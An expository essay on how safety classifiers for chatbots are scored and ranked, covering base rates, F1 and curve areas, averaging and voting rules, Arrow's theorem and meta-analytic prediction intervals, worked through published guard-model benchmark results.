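*WildGuard* lists only harmful prompts for HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, both of which were designed to test chat models. *HarmBench* (2024) has 510 harmful behaviours. *WildGuard* turned part of that collection into a classifier test with 239 harmful prompts, leaving out behaviours that needed an image or extra context.

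In *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 20 prompts for each of five areas of severe harm. They caution that real users may rarely send such blatant prompts, and that a chat model with a perfect result may still have safety problems. Ghosh and colleagues expect a good guard model to catch close to 100% of the prompts. The test can therefore identify a bad guard model but is little help in telling good ones apart.

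Recall would be clearer than F1 on sets where every prompt is harmful, because F1 shrinks large differences. On HarmBench, NemoGuard-8B's F1 of 75.2 means that it caught 60% of the prompts, and WildGuard-7B's 98.9 means that it caught 98%. A gap of 38 points in recall becomes a gap of 24 in F1. Readers also need to check which version of HarmBench a paper used, because the one in Lee and colleagues' experiments consists of 329 safe and 273 harmful chatbot responses, so scores on it also reflect false alarms.

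Including all-harmful sets in a pooled score also rewards developers for making their models flag too much. Górski and colleagues first chose their model's thresholds using part of Gadzi Język, which contains no safe text. With those thresholds, the model flagged every safe text they later gave it. When they chose new thresholds using a mix of safe and harmful texts, the model flagged 5.5% of safe texts. But its pooled F1 on Gadzi Język fell from 0.932 to 0.778, so the unusable first version scored much higher on that benchmark.

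### Areas under curves

Many classifiers output a probability, and the user chooses a threshold above which to flag a text. Researchers can summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. This area is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random safe one. Recall depends only on the harmful examples and the false-positive rate only on the safe ones, so changing the share of harmful examples doesn't change the curve, apart from sampling error.

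The precision-recall curve changes with the share of harmful examples, because precision depends on that share. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) derives how much precision changes at each level of recall. A classifier that assigns scores at random has a ROC area of 0.5 whatever the share, but its precision-recall area is roughly equal to the share.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express the two areas in similar forms:

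ROC area = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) · E[FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen harmful example, used as the threshold, E is the average over such choices, and the flag rate is the share of all examples that score above t. The base rate enters the second formula through both the factor (1 − p) and the flag rate.

With no safe examples that factor is zero, so the precision-recall area is 1 however bad the model is. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) reports four versions of a small guard model that all had an area of 1 on the HarmBench prompts, though their F1 scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. The best earlier result it lists for comparison is an area of 0.90, which is impossible on an all-harmful set, so that result probably comes from the HarmBench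 responses. The ROC area is undefined on such sets, because there is no false-positive rate to plot.

Many researchers prefer the precision-recall area when harmful examples are rare. They argue that even a tiny false-positive rate can then produce more false alarms than hits, which the ROC area barely reflects. McDermott and colleagues deny that the precision-recall area is better in general. They prove that swapping a harmful example with a safe one ranked just above it raises the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top. They also prove that when a test set mixes two groups and harmful examples are rare enough in one, the swap that raises the precision-recall area most is almost certain to be in the other group, provided the model's probabilities are accurate for the group where harmful examples are rare. Merging ToxicChat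 with a mostly harmful dataset and computing a single precision-recall area could create a similar bias.

The ROC area has the opposite weakness, since it does not measure how well the model works at the threshold people will use. An early version of Górski and colleagues' model had ROC areas of 0.93 for sexual content and 0.94 for self-harm on Gadzi Język. But its probabilities were far too low, and at the default threshold its F1, averaged over the five categories, was only 0.18. Fitting the thresholds to the test set raised the F1 to 0.60 without changing the ranking of the prompts. Some guard models return only a verdict, which gives one point on the ROC curve instead of an area.

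### Correcting to a common base rate

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, keep F1 but recompute precision as if every dataset had the same reference base rate, p₀. They do this by reweighting the false alarms:

corrected precision = TP / (TP + w · FP), where w = p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))

Corrected F1 is the harmonic mean of this precision and recall. For the constant classifier on ToxicChat and a reference rate of 50%, w is 0.077, so the 378 false alarms count as 29. Precision rises from 0.45 to 0.91 and F1 from 0.59 to 0.88. The other three sets with safe examples also give 0.88, as expected, since the classifier is the same. An all-harmful set can't be corrected because it contains no evidence about false alarms. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same corrected F1.

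Such corrections make datasets comparable, but a 50% reference rate can hide how a model would perform in use, where harmful texts are often rare. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the constant classifier's precision is 10% and its F1 is 0.17. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (*Bielik Guard*, 2026) ran several guard models on 3,000 random, unfiltered prompts from Polish chatbot users, and annotators checked each flagged prompt against the taxonomy of the model that flagged it. The smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 19.4% of the prompts, and only 11.4% of its flags were correct. The small version of Bielik Guard flagged 2.8% of the prompts, and 78% of its flags were correct. These two models each correctly flagged about 2.2% of all prompts, though not necessarily the same ones.

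Górski and colleagues tested the same Qwen model on PolyGuard-PL, a set of translated prompts that is 44% harmful. Its F1 was 0.77, and its precision works out at 86%. If only 3% of the prompts had been harmful, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 20%. Górski and colleagues say that both their results and those of Wróbel and colleagues are correct for the texts each team used, and that the ranking of models doesn't carry over from one set of texts to the other.

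Other researchers adjust scores to a realistic share of harmful examples instead of an even split. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict language models' misbehaviour, computes precision at a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its alarms are right. At 8%, a monitor that catches 75% of cases can meet that standard only if its false-positive rate is below about 2.8%. No monitor tested met the standard. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with 100 attacks among 100,000 interactions. A defence that stops 90% of the attacks and wrongly interrupts only 0.1% of harmless interactions still has a precision of 47%. The paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since the true one is seldom known.

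The share of each type of harm also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the rate at which chat models fail to refuse each type of harmful request by how common that type is in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. A 1% failure rate has much larger consequences for a common type of request than for a rare one.

The dispute is largely about which reference rate, p₀, to use. McDermott and colleagues distinguish comparing models in general, when nobody yet knows the base rate or how serious each kind of error will be, from choosing one for a particular use. A common reference rate suits the first purpose, and the expected base rate suits the second. Siblini and colleagues suggest using the lowest base rate that a product is likely to meet, as a worst case. They also warn that p₀ sets how much false alarms count relative to hits, and so can change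 which model ranks first. Choosing p₀ arbitrarily therefore sets that weight implicitly. In Siblini and colleagues' experiments on four datasets with very few positive examples, scores corrected to 50% ranked models more like the ROC area than like the original metrics.

### Equal base rates, unequal difficulty

All these corrections keep recall and the false-positive rate fixed. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) states that this requires assuming class shares are the only important difference between datasets. That is seldom true of harm datasets, which also differ in their policies and in the difficulty of their examples.

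*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts, a base rate of 44%, the same as for the WildGuardTest prompts. An ordinary chat log with the same base rate would be easier to classify, because most of its safe messages would look nothing like a harmful request. For example, one real message quoted in *WildGuard* asks what a particular file does in PyTorch, a programming library. A guard model that never flags such messages may still flag a question about how to "kill" a process. WildGuardTest also has safe prompts modelled on XSTest's categories, so neither benchmark's false-positive rates can be applied to ordinary chat.

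Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. A diagnostic test that separates severely ill patients from healthy volunteers may do much worse on people who have similar symptoms from another cause. Its error rates depend on which sick and which healthy people were in the study, even if the share of sick people stays the same.

Górski and colleagues' model flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but with the same thresholds it flagged 58% of the non-hateful examples in HateCheck-PL, which include people quoting hate speech to condemn it. It also flagged 86% of the "neutral" posts in another dataset, but many of those contain profanity, so that figure reflects a different definition of harm more than the difficulty of the posts. *Exstill* (2026) reports that a new guard model, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, flagged 9.8% of PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. That was less than half the rate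 of Qwen3Guard-4B, although the two models were within a point of each other at detecting harm.

Real traffic can be harder to classify than a benchmark. The smallest Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 17% of safe prompts from Polish users and 8.5% of safe prompts in PolyGuard-PL, although the two research teams may have counted "controversial" verdicts differently. In Lee and colleagues' results, Llama Guard 3-1B wrongly flagged 15% of safe ToxicChat messages and 3% of safe chatbot responses to XSTest prompts. A chatbot's answer to the question about killing a process leaves little room for misunderstanding. Some of the ToxicChat false alarms may also come from the dataset's permissive labels.

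ToxicChat shows how base rate and difficulty can change together. *WildGuard* uses a version of its test set with the same 362 harmful prompts but only 2,491 safe ones, instead of the 4,721 in Lee and colleagues' version. This smaller version includes only messages labelled by people, so the 2,230 missing messages are probably among those that Perspective had marked safe. If the constant classifier's false-positive rate stayed at 8%, the higher base rate would raise its F1 from 0.59 to 0.71. But if it had correctly classified all the missing messages as safe, all 378 of its false positives would remain. Its false-positive rate would rise to 15%, and its F1 would stay at 0.59. A correction that adjusted only for the base rate would then be wrong by 12 points.

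## Can the choice of averaging rule change which model wins?

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard-8B ranks first on English prompts with an average F1 of 90.0, ahead of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B at 87.0. That average uses loose mode, which passes controversial prompts, on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and strict mode, which flags them, on the other five datasets. In a single mode, Qwen3Guard-8B averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), and PolyGuard ranks first. The smaller versions also lose their lead over PolyGuard. With the better mode chosen for each dataset, the 0.6-billion-parameter model averages 88.1 and the 4-billion-parameter model 89.3, but neither averages more than 86.2 in a single mode.

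The 90.0 is still a useful estimate of performance for a user who knows which policy applies and picks the matching mode. A company can find that mode by testing both on its own labelled examples. Luck probably adds little to the figure, because the Qwen team chose between only two scores per dataset, and on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis those scores differ by 12 to 16 points. Picking the highest of many scores tends to overstate the winner more, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that the top score was more than one point too high on 7 of 14 leaderboards.

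A user who always picked the worse mode would average 82.5, and one who picked the better mode 60% of the time would match PolyGuard. A fairer comparison would also let the user choose between competing models. A user who picked the better of NemoGuard-8B and PolyGuard on each dataset would average 88.6. Qwen3Guard's 90.0 is still higher, so its two modes are an advantage for users who can choose between them.

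### Leaving out two datasets

Without the two all-harmful datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, WildGuard-7B's average falls from 85.8 to 80.4 and NemoGuard's from 82.9 to 81.3, which puts NemoGuard ahead. Llama Guard 4 drops from 75.9 to 67.2, which moves it from more than five points ahead of both versions of ShieldGemma to behind them.

F1 on an all-harmful set does not count false alarms, so it is in effect a different measure from F1 on a mixed set. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, warns that averaging scores made under different scoring rules can make the ranking depend on those rules. One model in the audit scored 45.7% or 86.6% on the same test, depending on how the researchers extracted the answers from its output.

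Even with equal weights, datasets don't have equal influence. On SimpleSafetyTests, the scores of PolyGuard, WildGuard, NemoGuard and the two modes of Qwen3Guard-8B all lie within 2.6 points, so that dataset hardly affects their order in the average. On HarmBench they spread over 24.8 points. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) shows that adding random label noise to some of a benchmark's tasks can substantially change the overall ranking, because the noise squeezes the models' scores together without changing their order on those tasks. Harm datasets with more labelling mistakes should likewise have less influence on an average, even though nobody intended this.

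### A case where two rules disagree

Suppose two guard models take two tests. Set 1 has 50 harmful examples among 1,000, and set 2 has 150 among 200.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1: hits / false alarms / misses | 45 / 20 / 5 | 30 / 15 / 20 |
| Set 1: F1 | 0.783 | 0.632 |
| Set 2: hits / false alarms / misses | 105 / 5 / 45 | 140 / 8 / 10 |
| Set 2: F1 | 0.808 | 0.940 |
| Macro average | **0.795** | 0.786 |
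| Pooled-count score | 0.800 | **0.865** |
| Size-weighted mean | **0.787** | 0.683 |

Model A leads by 0.151 on set 1, and model B leads by 0.132 on set 2. The macro average weights the two sets equally, so A wins because its lead is slightly larger. The pooled-count score weights each set by the number of examples labelled harmful plus the number flagged. These weights are 115 and 260 for A, and 95 and 298 for B. Set 2 therefore has 69% of the weight in A's score and 76% in B's, and B wins easily. Weighting by size counts set 1 five times as much as set 2, so A wins by about 0.10.

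Now suppose the publisher of set 2 releases it as two sets of 100 prompts, and each model scores the same on each half as it did on the whole. The macro average becomes 0.799 for A and 0.837 for B, so B now wins, although no verdict has changed. The pooled-count score stays the same because the total counts don't change.

The Qwen team's list comes close to such a split because Aegis and Aegis 2.0 are two versions of one NVIDIA project. In the third row below, the two together carry the weight of one dataset. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers this kind of weighting so that a group of similar tasks counts no more than any other group.

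| Rule | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | WildGuard | NemoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro average, seven datasets | **87.0** | 86.2 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 82.9 |
| Without the all-harmful sets | **82.1** | 80.8 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| Aegis and Aegis 2.0 as one | 86.8 | 85.8 | **87.5** | 85.9 | 82.7 |
| Size-weighted, without Aegis 2.0 | 78.5 | 76.5 | **83.5** | 77.9 | 79.0 |
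| Median score | 88.1 | **88.9** | 82.8 | **88.9** | 81.4 |
| Lowest score | 71.5 | 68.8 | **76.0** | 70.8 | 75.2 |

Every entry except NemoGuard comes first, or ties for first, under at least one rule. The size-weighted row uses the dataset sizes from WildGuard's experiments, whose settings the Qwen team says it generally followed. This gives ToxicChat 41% of the weight, and loose mode beats PolyGuard by 11 points on that dataset. If the same six datasets count equally, PolyGuard leads by 0.2 points.

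Choosing which datasets to average therefore sets priorities, even if unintentionally. If the Qwen team had included one more dataset as permissive as ToxicChat, loose mode would probably have had the highest single-mode average, and one more like Aegis would have helped strict mode. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) quotes the developers of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, acknowledging that they weighted tasks equally because they lacked a fair criterion for doing anything else.

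Humans rise from third place to first on SuperGLUE in Shavrina and Malykh's recalculation because it includes more tests, although they attribute the change to the averaging rule. They replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric or harmonic mean, both of which penalise low scores more, but they also added two diagnostic tests to the eight tasks in the official average. Humans lead the best model, DeBERTa, by 894.4 to 882.6 when all ten scores are added, but DeBERTa leads on the eight official tasks even by the harmonic mean. Shavrina and Malykh also report that humans rise from 16th to first on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, which may have the same explanation.

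### Ranks and pairwise wins

If scores on different datasets are not comparable, one remedy is to use only the order of the models on each dataset. Demšar describes several tests that do this fully or partly.

The simplest is the sign test, which counts the datasets on which one classifier beats another. It doesn't require scores to be comparable across datasets, but it is weak. With seven datasets, a classifier has to win on all seven for the result to be significant at the 5% level. None of the five entries in the table beats any other on all seven.

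The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which Demšar recommends for comparing two classifiers, ranks the differences between their scores by absolute size, smallest first, then adds up the ranks of each classifier's wins. It assumes only that a bigger difference on one dataset means more than a smaller difference on another. WildGuard's 23.7-point lead over NemoGuard on HarmBench gets rank 7, just above NemoGuard's 8.9-point lead on OpenAI Moderation at rank 6. The rank sums are 17 for WildGuard and 11 for NemoGuard. The smaller sum would have to be 2 or less for the result to be significant.

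For more than two classifiers, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. With N datasets, k classifiers and average ranks Rⱼ, its statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

PolyGuard has the best average rank of the five entries (2.43) and loose mode has the worst (3.43). The test statistic is 1.9, below the average of about 4 expected if all five were equally good. The approximation behind the test works best with more than ten datasets and more than five classifiers, but a value this low gives no reason to think that any of the five is better overall, though seven datasets can't show that they are equal either.

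Voting rules also use ranks, but they produce a winner instead of a significance level. In a Borda count, a model gets one point for each model it beats on each dataset. PolyGuard gets 18 points, strict mode 16, WildGuard 13, NemoGuard 12 and loose mode 11. Loose mode falls from second by the macro average to last, because its two large wins earn no more points than narrow ones would. Strict mode wins under the plurality rule, which counts only first places, because it is first outright on two datasets and tied for first on another.

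These are two of the eight rules in Vote'n'Rank. When Rofin and colleagues applied five of the eight to the SuperGLUE leaderboard, three produced a different winner from the mean. To test the rules' stability, they started with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a newcomer changed the existing order. This never happened with the mean. It happened about eight times per run with the Borda count and about three times with the Copeland rule, which subtracts each system's pairwise defeats from its pairwise victories.

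The Qwen team's table has the same problem. If we add ShieldGemma-27B to the five entries, WildGuard's Borda score rises from 13 to 18 because it beats ShieldGemma-27B on five datasets. NemoGuard's rises from 12 to 19 because it beats ShieldGemma-27B on all seven. NemoGuard therefore overtakes WildGuard, even though neither model's F1 scores have changed.

Pairwise majority avoids this by comparing two models at a time, so a third can't affect the result. PolyGuard beats every other single-mode entry in the Qwen team's table on a majority of the seven datasets. But if we drop the two all-harmful sets, three of the models form a circle:

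- PolyGuard beats loose mode on Aegis, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest.
- Loose mode beats NemoGuard on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and WildGuardTest.
- NemoGuard beats PolyGuard on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis 2.0.

Each win is by three datasets to two, and the wins form a cycle, so the three models cannot be ranked. Two of the individual comparisons are very close, at 0.3 and 0.5 points, and reversing either would break the cycle.

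### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings has some such defect. His theorem is about voters who rank candidates. Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks by treating datasets as voters and models as candidates. Translated in this way, the five conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) are:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every logically possible combination of dataset rankings, including ties.
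- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the models, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every dataset ranks one model strictly above another, so does the overall ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no dataset whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows, whatever the other datasets' rankings are.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how each dataset orders those two.

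If there are at least three models and a finite number of datasets, no method satisfies all five conditions. Pairwise majority violates social ordering, as the circle above illustrates. The Borda count violates independence. (Arrow's condition keeps the list of models fixed, and Zhang and Hardt extend it to lists that grow, as in the ShieldGemma example.)

Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone. A macro average also uses the size of each difference, so it can satisfy all the other conditions, and its order for two models depends only on their scores. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His reason is very close to Webb's objection, quoted by Demšar, to adding error rates from different domains. A researcher who accepts Webb's objection and switches to ranks is therefore subject to Arrow's theorem.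 One who keeps the average has to explain why a point of F1 means the same on every dataset.

Combining ranks instead of scores may not make a leaderboard more stable either. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. In both groups, the more the order of the models varied between tasks, the more the overall ranking could shift after changes that should have been irrelevant.

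Consistent rankings are still possible when the voters' disagreements have enough structure. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions, any one of which guarantees that pairwise majority produces a ranking without cycles. All three require at least three voters, and the first two require an odd number.

- Single-peaked: the models can stand in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side.
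- Group-separable: within any set of three or more models, there is a smaller group that each voter ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- Distance-restricted to degree one: any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

Rankings of guard models could plausibly be single-peaked if the models differed only in strictness. The models would form a line from permissive to strict, and the one nearest to a dataset's policy would score best on that dataset. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the top model on the median dataset would then win. But the three models in the circle don't fit this pattern, which requires that at least one of them never comes last. PolyGuard is last of the three on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, loose mode on both Aegis sets, and NemoGuard on WildGuardTest. Unless the two close comparisons are flukes, the datasets differ in more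 than how strict their policies are.

Gordienko and colleagues tested their conditions on results from HELM, a set of language-model evaluations, for MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects. They treated metrics such as accuracy and speed as the voters, rather than datasets. When all the metrics were variants of accuracy, 99% of the combinations of models and metrics were single-peaked in every subject. When the combination included a measure of efficiency, only 33% were. So the conditions usually hold when the voters measure nearly the same thing, which is also when combining them is least controversial. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent ranking. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, only 4 met one of the conditions, but 40 produced a consistent ranking.

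### Training on a few datasets

The rules also differ in how easily a developer can exploit them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many datasets a developer would have to train a given model on to make it rank first. They assumed that training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged. The table gives the number needed for the median model on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

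| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the average share of competitors that a model beats, and it gives the same order as the Borda count when there are no ties. It is the hardest of the four rules to exploit because, unlike with a plain mean, a perfect score on one task can't make up for many narrow defeats elsewhere. Assuming a perfect score favours the developer, since real training may raise the score less and may lower scores on other tasks.

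Under the same assumption, WildGuard could pass PolyGuard in the Qwen team's table by training on ToxicChat alone. It would need a score of only 79.5 there, up from 70.8. NemoGuard would need to train on two datasets to do the same. Training on examples labelled under a dataset's guideline is an ordinary way to learn its policy, so developers can gain in this way without cheating.

HELM originally used mean win rate because its tests used metrics on different scales. In 2025, a new version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score because win rates depend on which models are on the list and are sensitive to small differences in scores.

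### What ranks cannot repair

Guard-model rankings are also sensitive to small differences. PolyGuard beats strict mode on four datasets and loses on three, but two of its four wins are narrow. On SimpleSafetyTests, PolyGuard caught all 100 prompts and strict mode caught 99. On Aegis 2.0, the difference is 0.2 points.

More careful testing could settle such close results, but the winner on each dataset would still be the model that best matches that dataset's own guideline. PolyGuard beats loose mode on five datasets and loses on two, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which have the most permissive labels. A company with a similarly permissive policy should probably ignore the five-to-two count and choose loose mode, which leads by 11.3 and 7.2 points on those two. The count depends on how many strict and how many permissive datasets the Qwen team happened to include.

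## What do heterogeneity statistics say about such an average?

Medical researchers have combined results from dissimilar studies for decades, and they have statistics for how far the results disagree. Their technique, meta-analysis, takes a weighted mean of the results of separate studies on a similar question. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for authors of Cochrane's medical evidence reviews, give the general formula. If study k has result yₖ and weight wₖ,

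pooled mean = Σ wₖyₖ / Σ wₖ

A macro average of benchmark scores is a weighted average with equal weights. Medical researchers often weight study k by wₖ = 1/sₖ² instead, where sₖ is the standard error of the study's result (the typical size of its sampling error). This gives the most weight to precise studies, which are usually the large ones.

### Three readings of a pooled mean

A guard model's true score on a dataset is the score it would get on an endless supply of texts collected and labelled the same way. What a pooled mean estimates depends on how the true scores on different datasets are related. In *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018) distinguish three models of this relationship.

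The common-effect model assumes that every study has the same true value and that results differ only because of sampling error. Pooling then gives a more precise estimate of that value. Rice and colleagues consider this assumption plausible only when the studies are close to replicates, and harm benchmarks are not. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard-7B has an F1 of 70.8 on ToxicChat and 98.9 on HarmBench, a gap much larger than the few points of sampling error expected on sets of this size.

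The fixed-effects model, with a plural "s", assumes nothing about how the true values are related. Its pooled mean estimates the average true value in the studies included. Rice and colleagues show that this estimate and its standard error remain valid however much the true values differ, although many textbooks forbid the analysis when studies disagree. The model does not support conclusions about any other study.

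The random-effects model treats the true values as draws from a population of possible studies. The pooled mean estimates the mean of that population, and the spread of the true values indicates what a new study might find.

The fixed-effects reading is always valid for a macro average. For example, WildGuard's 85.8 estimates its mean true F1 on the seven datasets the Qwen team chose. But someone choosing a guard model for a new product needs to know how it performs on texts that aren't in any of the seven, and only the random-effects reading covers those.

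In *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects, and fixed effects approaches*, Stevens objects that the fixed-effects target is post hoc, because the variances of whichever studies the reviewers happen to find define it. This is less of a problem for a macro average, whose weights are equal from the start, but its target still depends on the list of datasets.

The choice of model also determines whether datasets should be weighted by size or equally, which developers disagree about. Under the common-effect model, a dataset with a standard error of 1 point gets nine times the weight of one with a standard error of 3. Under the random-effects model, the weights are 1/(sₖ² + τ²), where sₖ is the standard error of dataset k and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true values. If τ is 10 points, the two weights are 1/101 and 1/109, which are almost equal. So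 when datasets differ much more than sampling error can explain, the macro average, which weights them equally, is close to the random-effects estimate.

Trials of intravenous magnesium for heart attacks are a well-known case where the weights matter. Several small trials indicated a benefit, while two large ones, with 58,050 and 6,213 participants, found none. Rice and colleagues write that the usefulness of the fixed-effects mean depends on whether the combined participants represent the patients of interest, or whether the small trials covered kinds of patients who deserve more weight. ToxicChat calls for the same judgement because it has far more examples than most harm datasets.

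### Q, tau² and I²

Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances between the K results and their pooled mean, each divided by its sampling variance:

Q = Σ wₖ(yₖ − ȳ)², with wₖ = 1/sₖ² and ȳ = Σ wₖyₖ / Σ wₖ

If all the true values are equal, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, so its average is K − 1. A much larger Q means the results vary more than sampling error would explain, which is evidence that the true values differ (heterogeneity). Q tends to grow with the number and size of the studies, so it can be used to test for heterogeneity but not to measure how much the true values vary.

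The between-study variance, τ², does measure that. The simplest of several estimators is

τ² = (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σ wₖ − Σ wₖ² / Σ wₖ)

or zero if the result is negative. Its square root τ is in the same units as the results, so for guard models it is in points of F1 or recall.

I² is the share of the variation between results that comes from heterogeneity instead of sampling error:

I² = (Q − (K − 1)) / Q

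again with a minimum of zero. When the studies have similar standard errors s, I² is approximately τ²/(τ² + s²). Deeks and colleagues offer a rough guide in which an I² below 40% might not be important and one above 75% is considerable, but they warn that such thresholds can mislead.

For benchmarks the thresholds are especially misleading, because test sets are often large. Suppose a guard model's true recall varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 5 points around a mean of 85%. The sampling variance of recall is about 0.85 × 0.15 / n on a dataset with n harmful examples, which gives these values:

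| Harmful examples per dataset | Standard error of recall | I² if τ is 5 points | I² if τ is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 66% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 95% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 99.5% | 89% |

The true recalls have the same spread in every row of the third column, with about 95% of them between 75% and 95%, so I² rises only because sampling error shrinks. A 1-point spread, which few users would care about, produces a higher I² with 10,000 examples per dataset than a 5-point spread does with 100.

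In *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) found the same effect with medical data. They simulated larger versions of 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, keeping the underlying τ² fixed. When the trials became 64 times as precise, I² rose from 18.6% to 96.0%, while the estimates of τ² varied without a clear trend. They advise researchers to decide whether to pool based on whether τ is large enough to matter in practice.

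Yang, Lin and Tong (2021), in *IQ*, want to replace I² with a measure that divides τ² by the sum of τ² and the variance of individual observations, so that study size doesn't affect it. In their example with three populations, I² is 19.4%, 70.6% or 96% depending on whether each study has 4, 40 or 400 patients, while the new measure is always 5.7%. In the recall example with a τ of 5 points, it would be about 2% for every dataset size. The measure is stable, but single hits and misses vary so much that it makes a spread from 75% to 95% look negligible, so reporting τ in points is clearer.

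### Predicting the result on a new dataset

A confidence interval for a pooled mean shows how uncertain the mean is. With enough datasets it can be very narrow even if the true scores differ widely. A prediction interval is the range in which the result on a new, similar dataset is expected to fall. Deeks and colleagues give a simple version,

M ± t · √(τ² + SE(M)²)

where M is the pooled mean and SE(M) its standard error. The multiplier t is the value that a t-distributed variable exceeds only 2.5% of the time, given K − 1 degrees of freedom.

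In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) show how different the two intervals can be by reanalysing seven trials of vortioxetine, an antidepressant. On a 60-point depression scale, patients on the drug improved by 3.6 points more than those on placebo, with a confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.0. The widest of their prediction intervals ran from 8.1 points better than placebo to 0.9 points worse. The average effect is clearly positive, but the drug may do nothing in some similar groups of patients.

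We can do the same for two guard models in the Qwen team's table, NemoGuard-8B and WildGuard-7B. Subtracting WildGuard's F1 from NemoGuard's on each dataset removes the effect of overall difficulty that the two models share. The differences are +4.8 on ToxicChat, +8.9 on OpenAI Moderation, −8.0 on Aegis, +6.1 on Aegis 2.0, −1.0 on SimpleSafetyTests, −23.7 on HarmBench and −7.3 on WildGuardTest.

The mean is −2.9 and the standard deviation, s, is 11.3. If we ignore sampling error within each dataset, s serves as the estimate of τ, and SE(M) is 11.3/√7 = 4.3. The value of t for six degrees of freedom is 2.45. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is therefore −2.9 ± 10.4, or about −13 to +8, and the prediction interval is

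−2.9 ± 2.45 · √(11.3² + 4.3²) = −2.9 ± 29.5

or about −32 to +27. The macro average puts WildGuard ahead by 2.9 points, but on a new dataset of the same kind either model could win by more than 20.

*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting the share of comparable studies in which a treatment would help or harm. Under the same t-distribution, WildGuard would have the higher F1 on about 59% of new datasets and NemoGuard on about 41%.

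The table repeats the calculation for other pairs.

| Difference in F1 | Mean | 95% interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard minus WildGuard | −2.9 | −13 to +8 | −32 to +27 |
| The same, without HarmBench | +0.6 | −7 to +8 | −19 to +20 |
| PolyGuard minus WildGuard | +1.2 | −1 to +3 | −4 to +7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict minus loose | −0.1 | −9 to +9 | −27 to +26 |

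PolyGuard and WildGuard have similar strengths, so the average gap between them is a reasonable estimate of the gap a user would see on another dataset, but the average gap between the two modes of Qwen3Guard is a very poor one.

### How far to trust these intervals

Ignoring sampling error makes little difference here. If each of NemoGuard's seven differences had a standard error of 3 points, which is probably an overestimate, Q would be 85, compared with a typical value of 6 if the true differences were all equal, and I² would be 93%. The estimate of τ would drop only from 11.3 to 10.9, and the prediction interval would narrow by about a point at each end.

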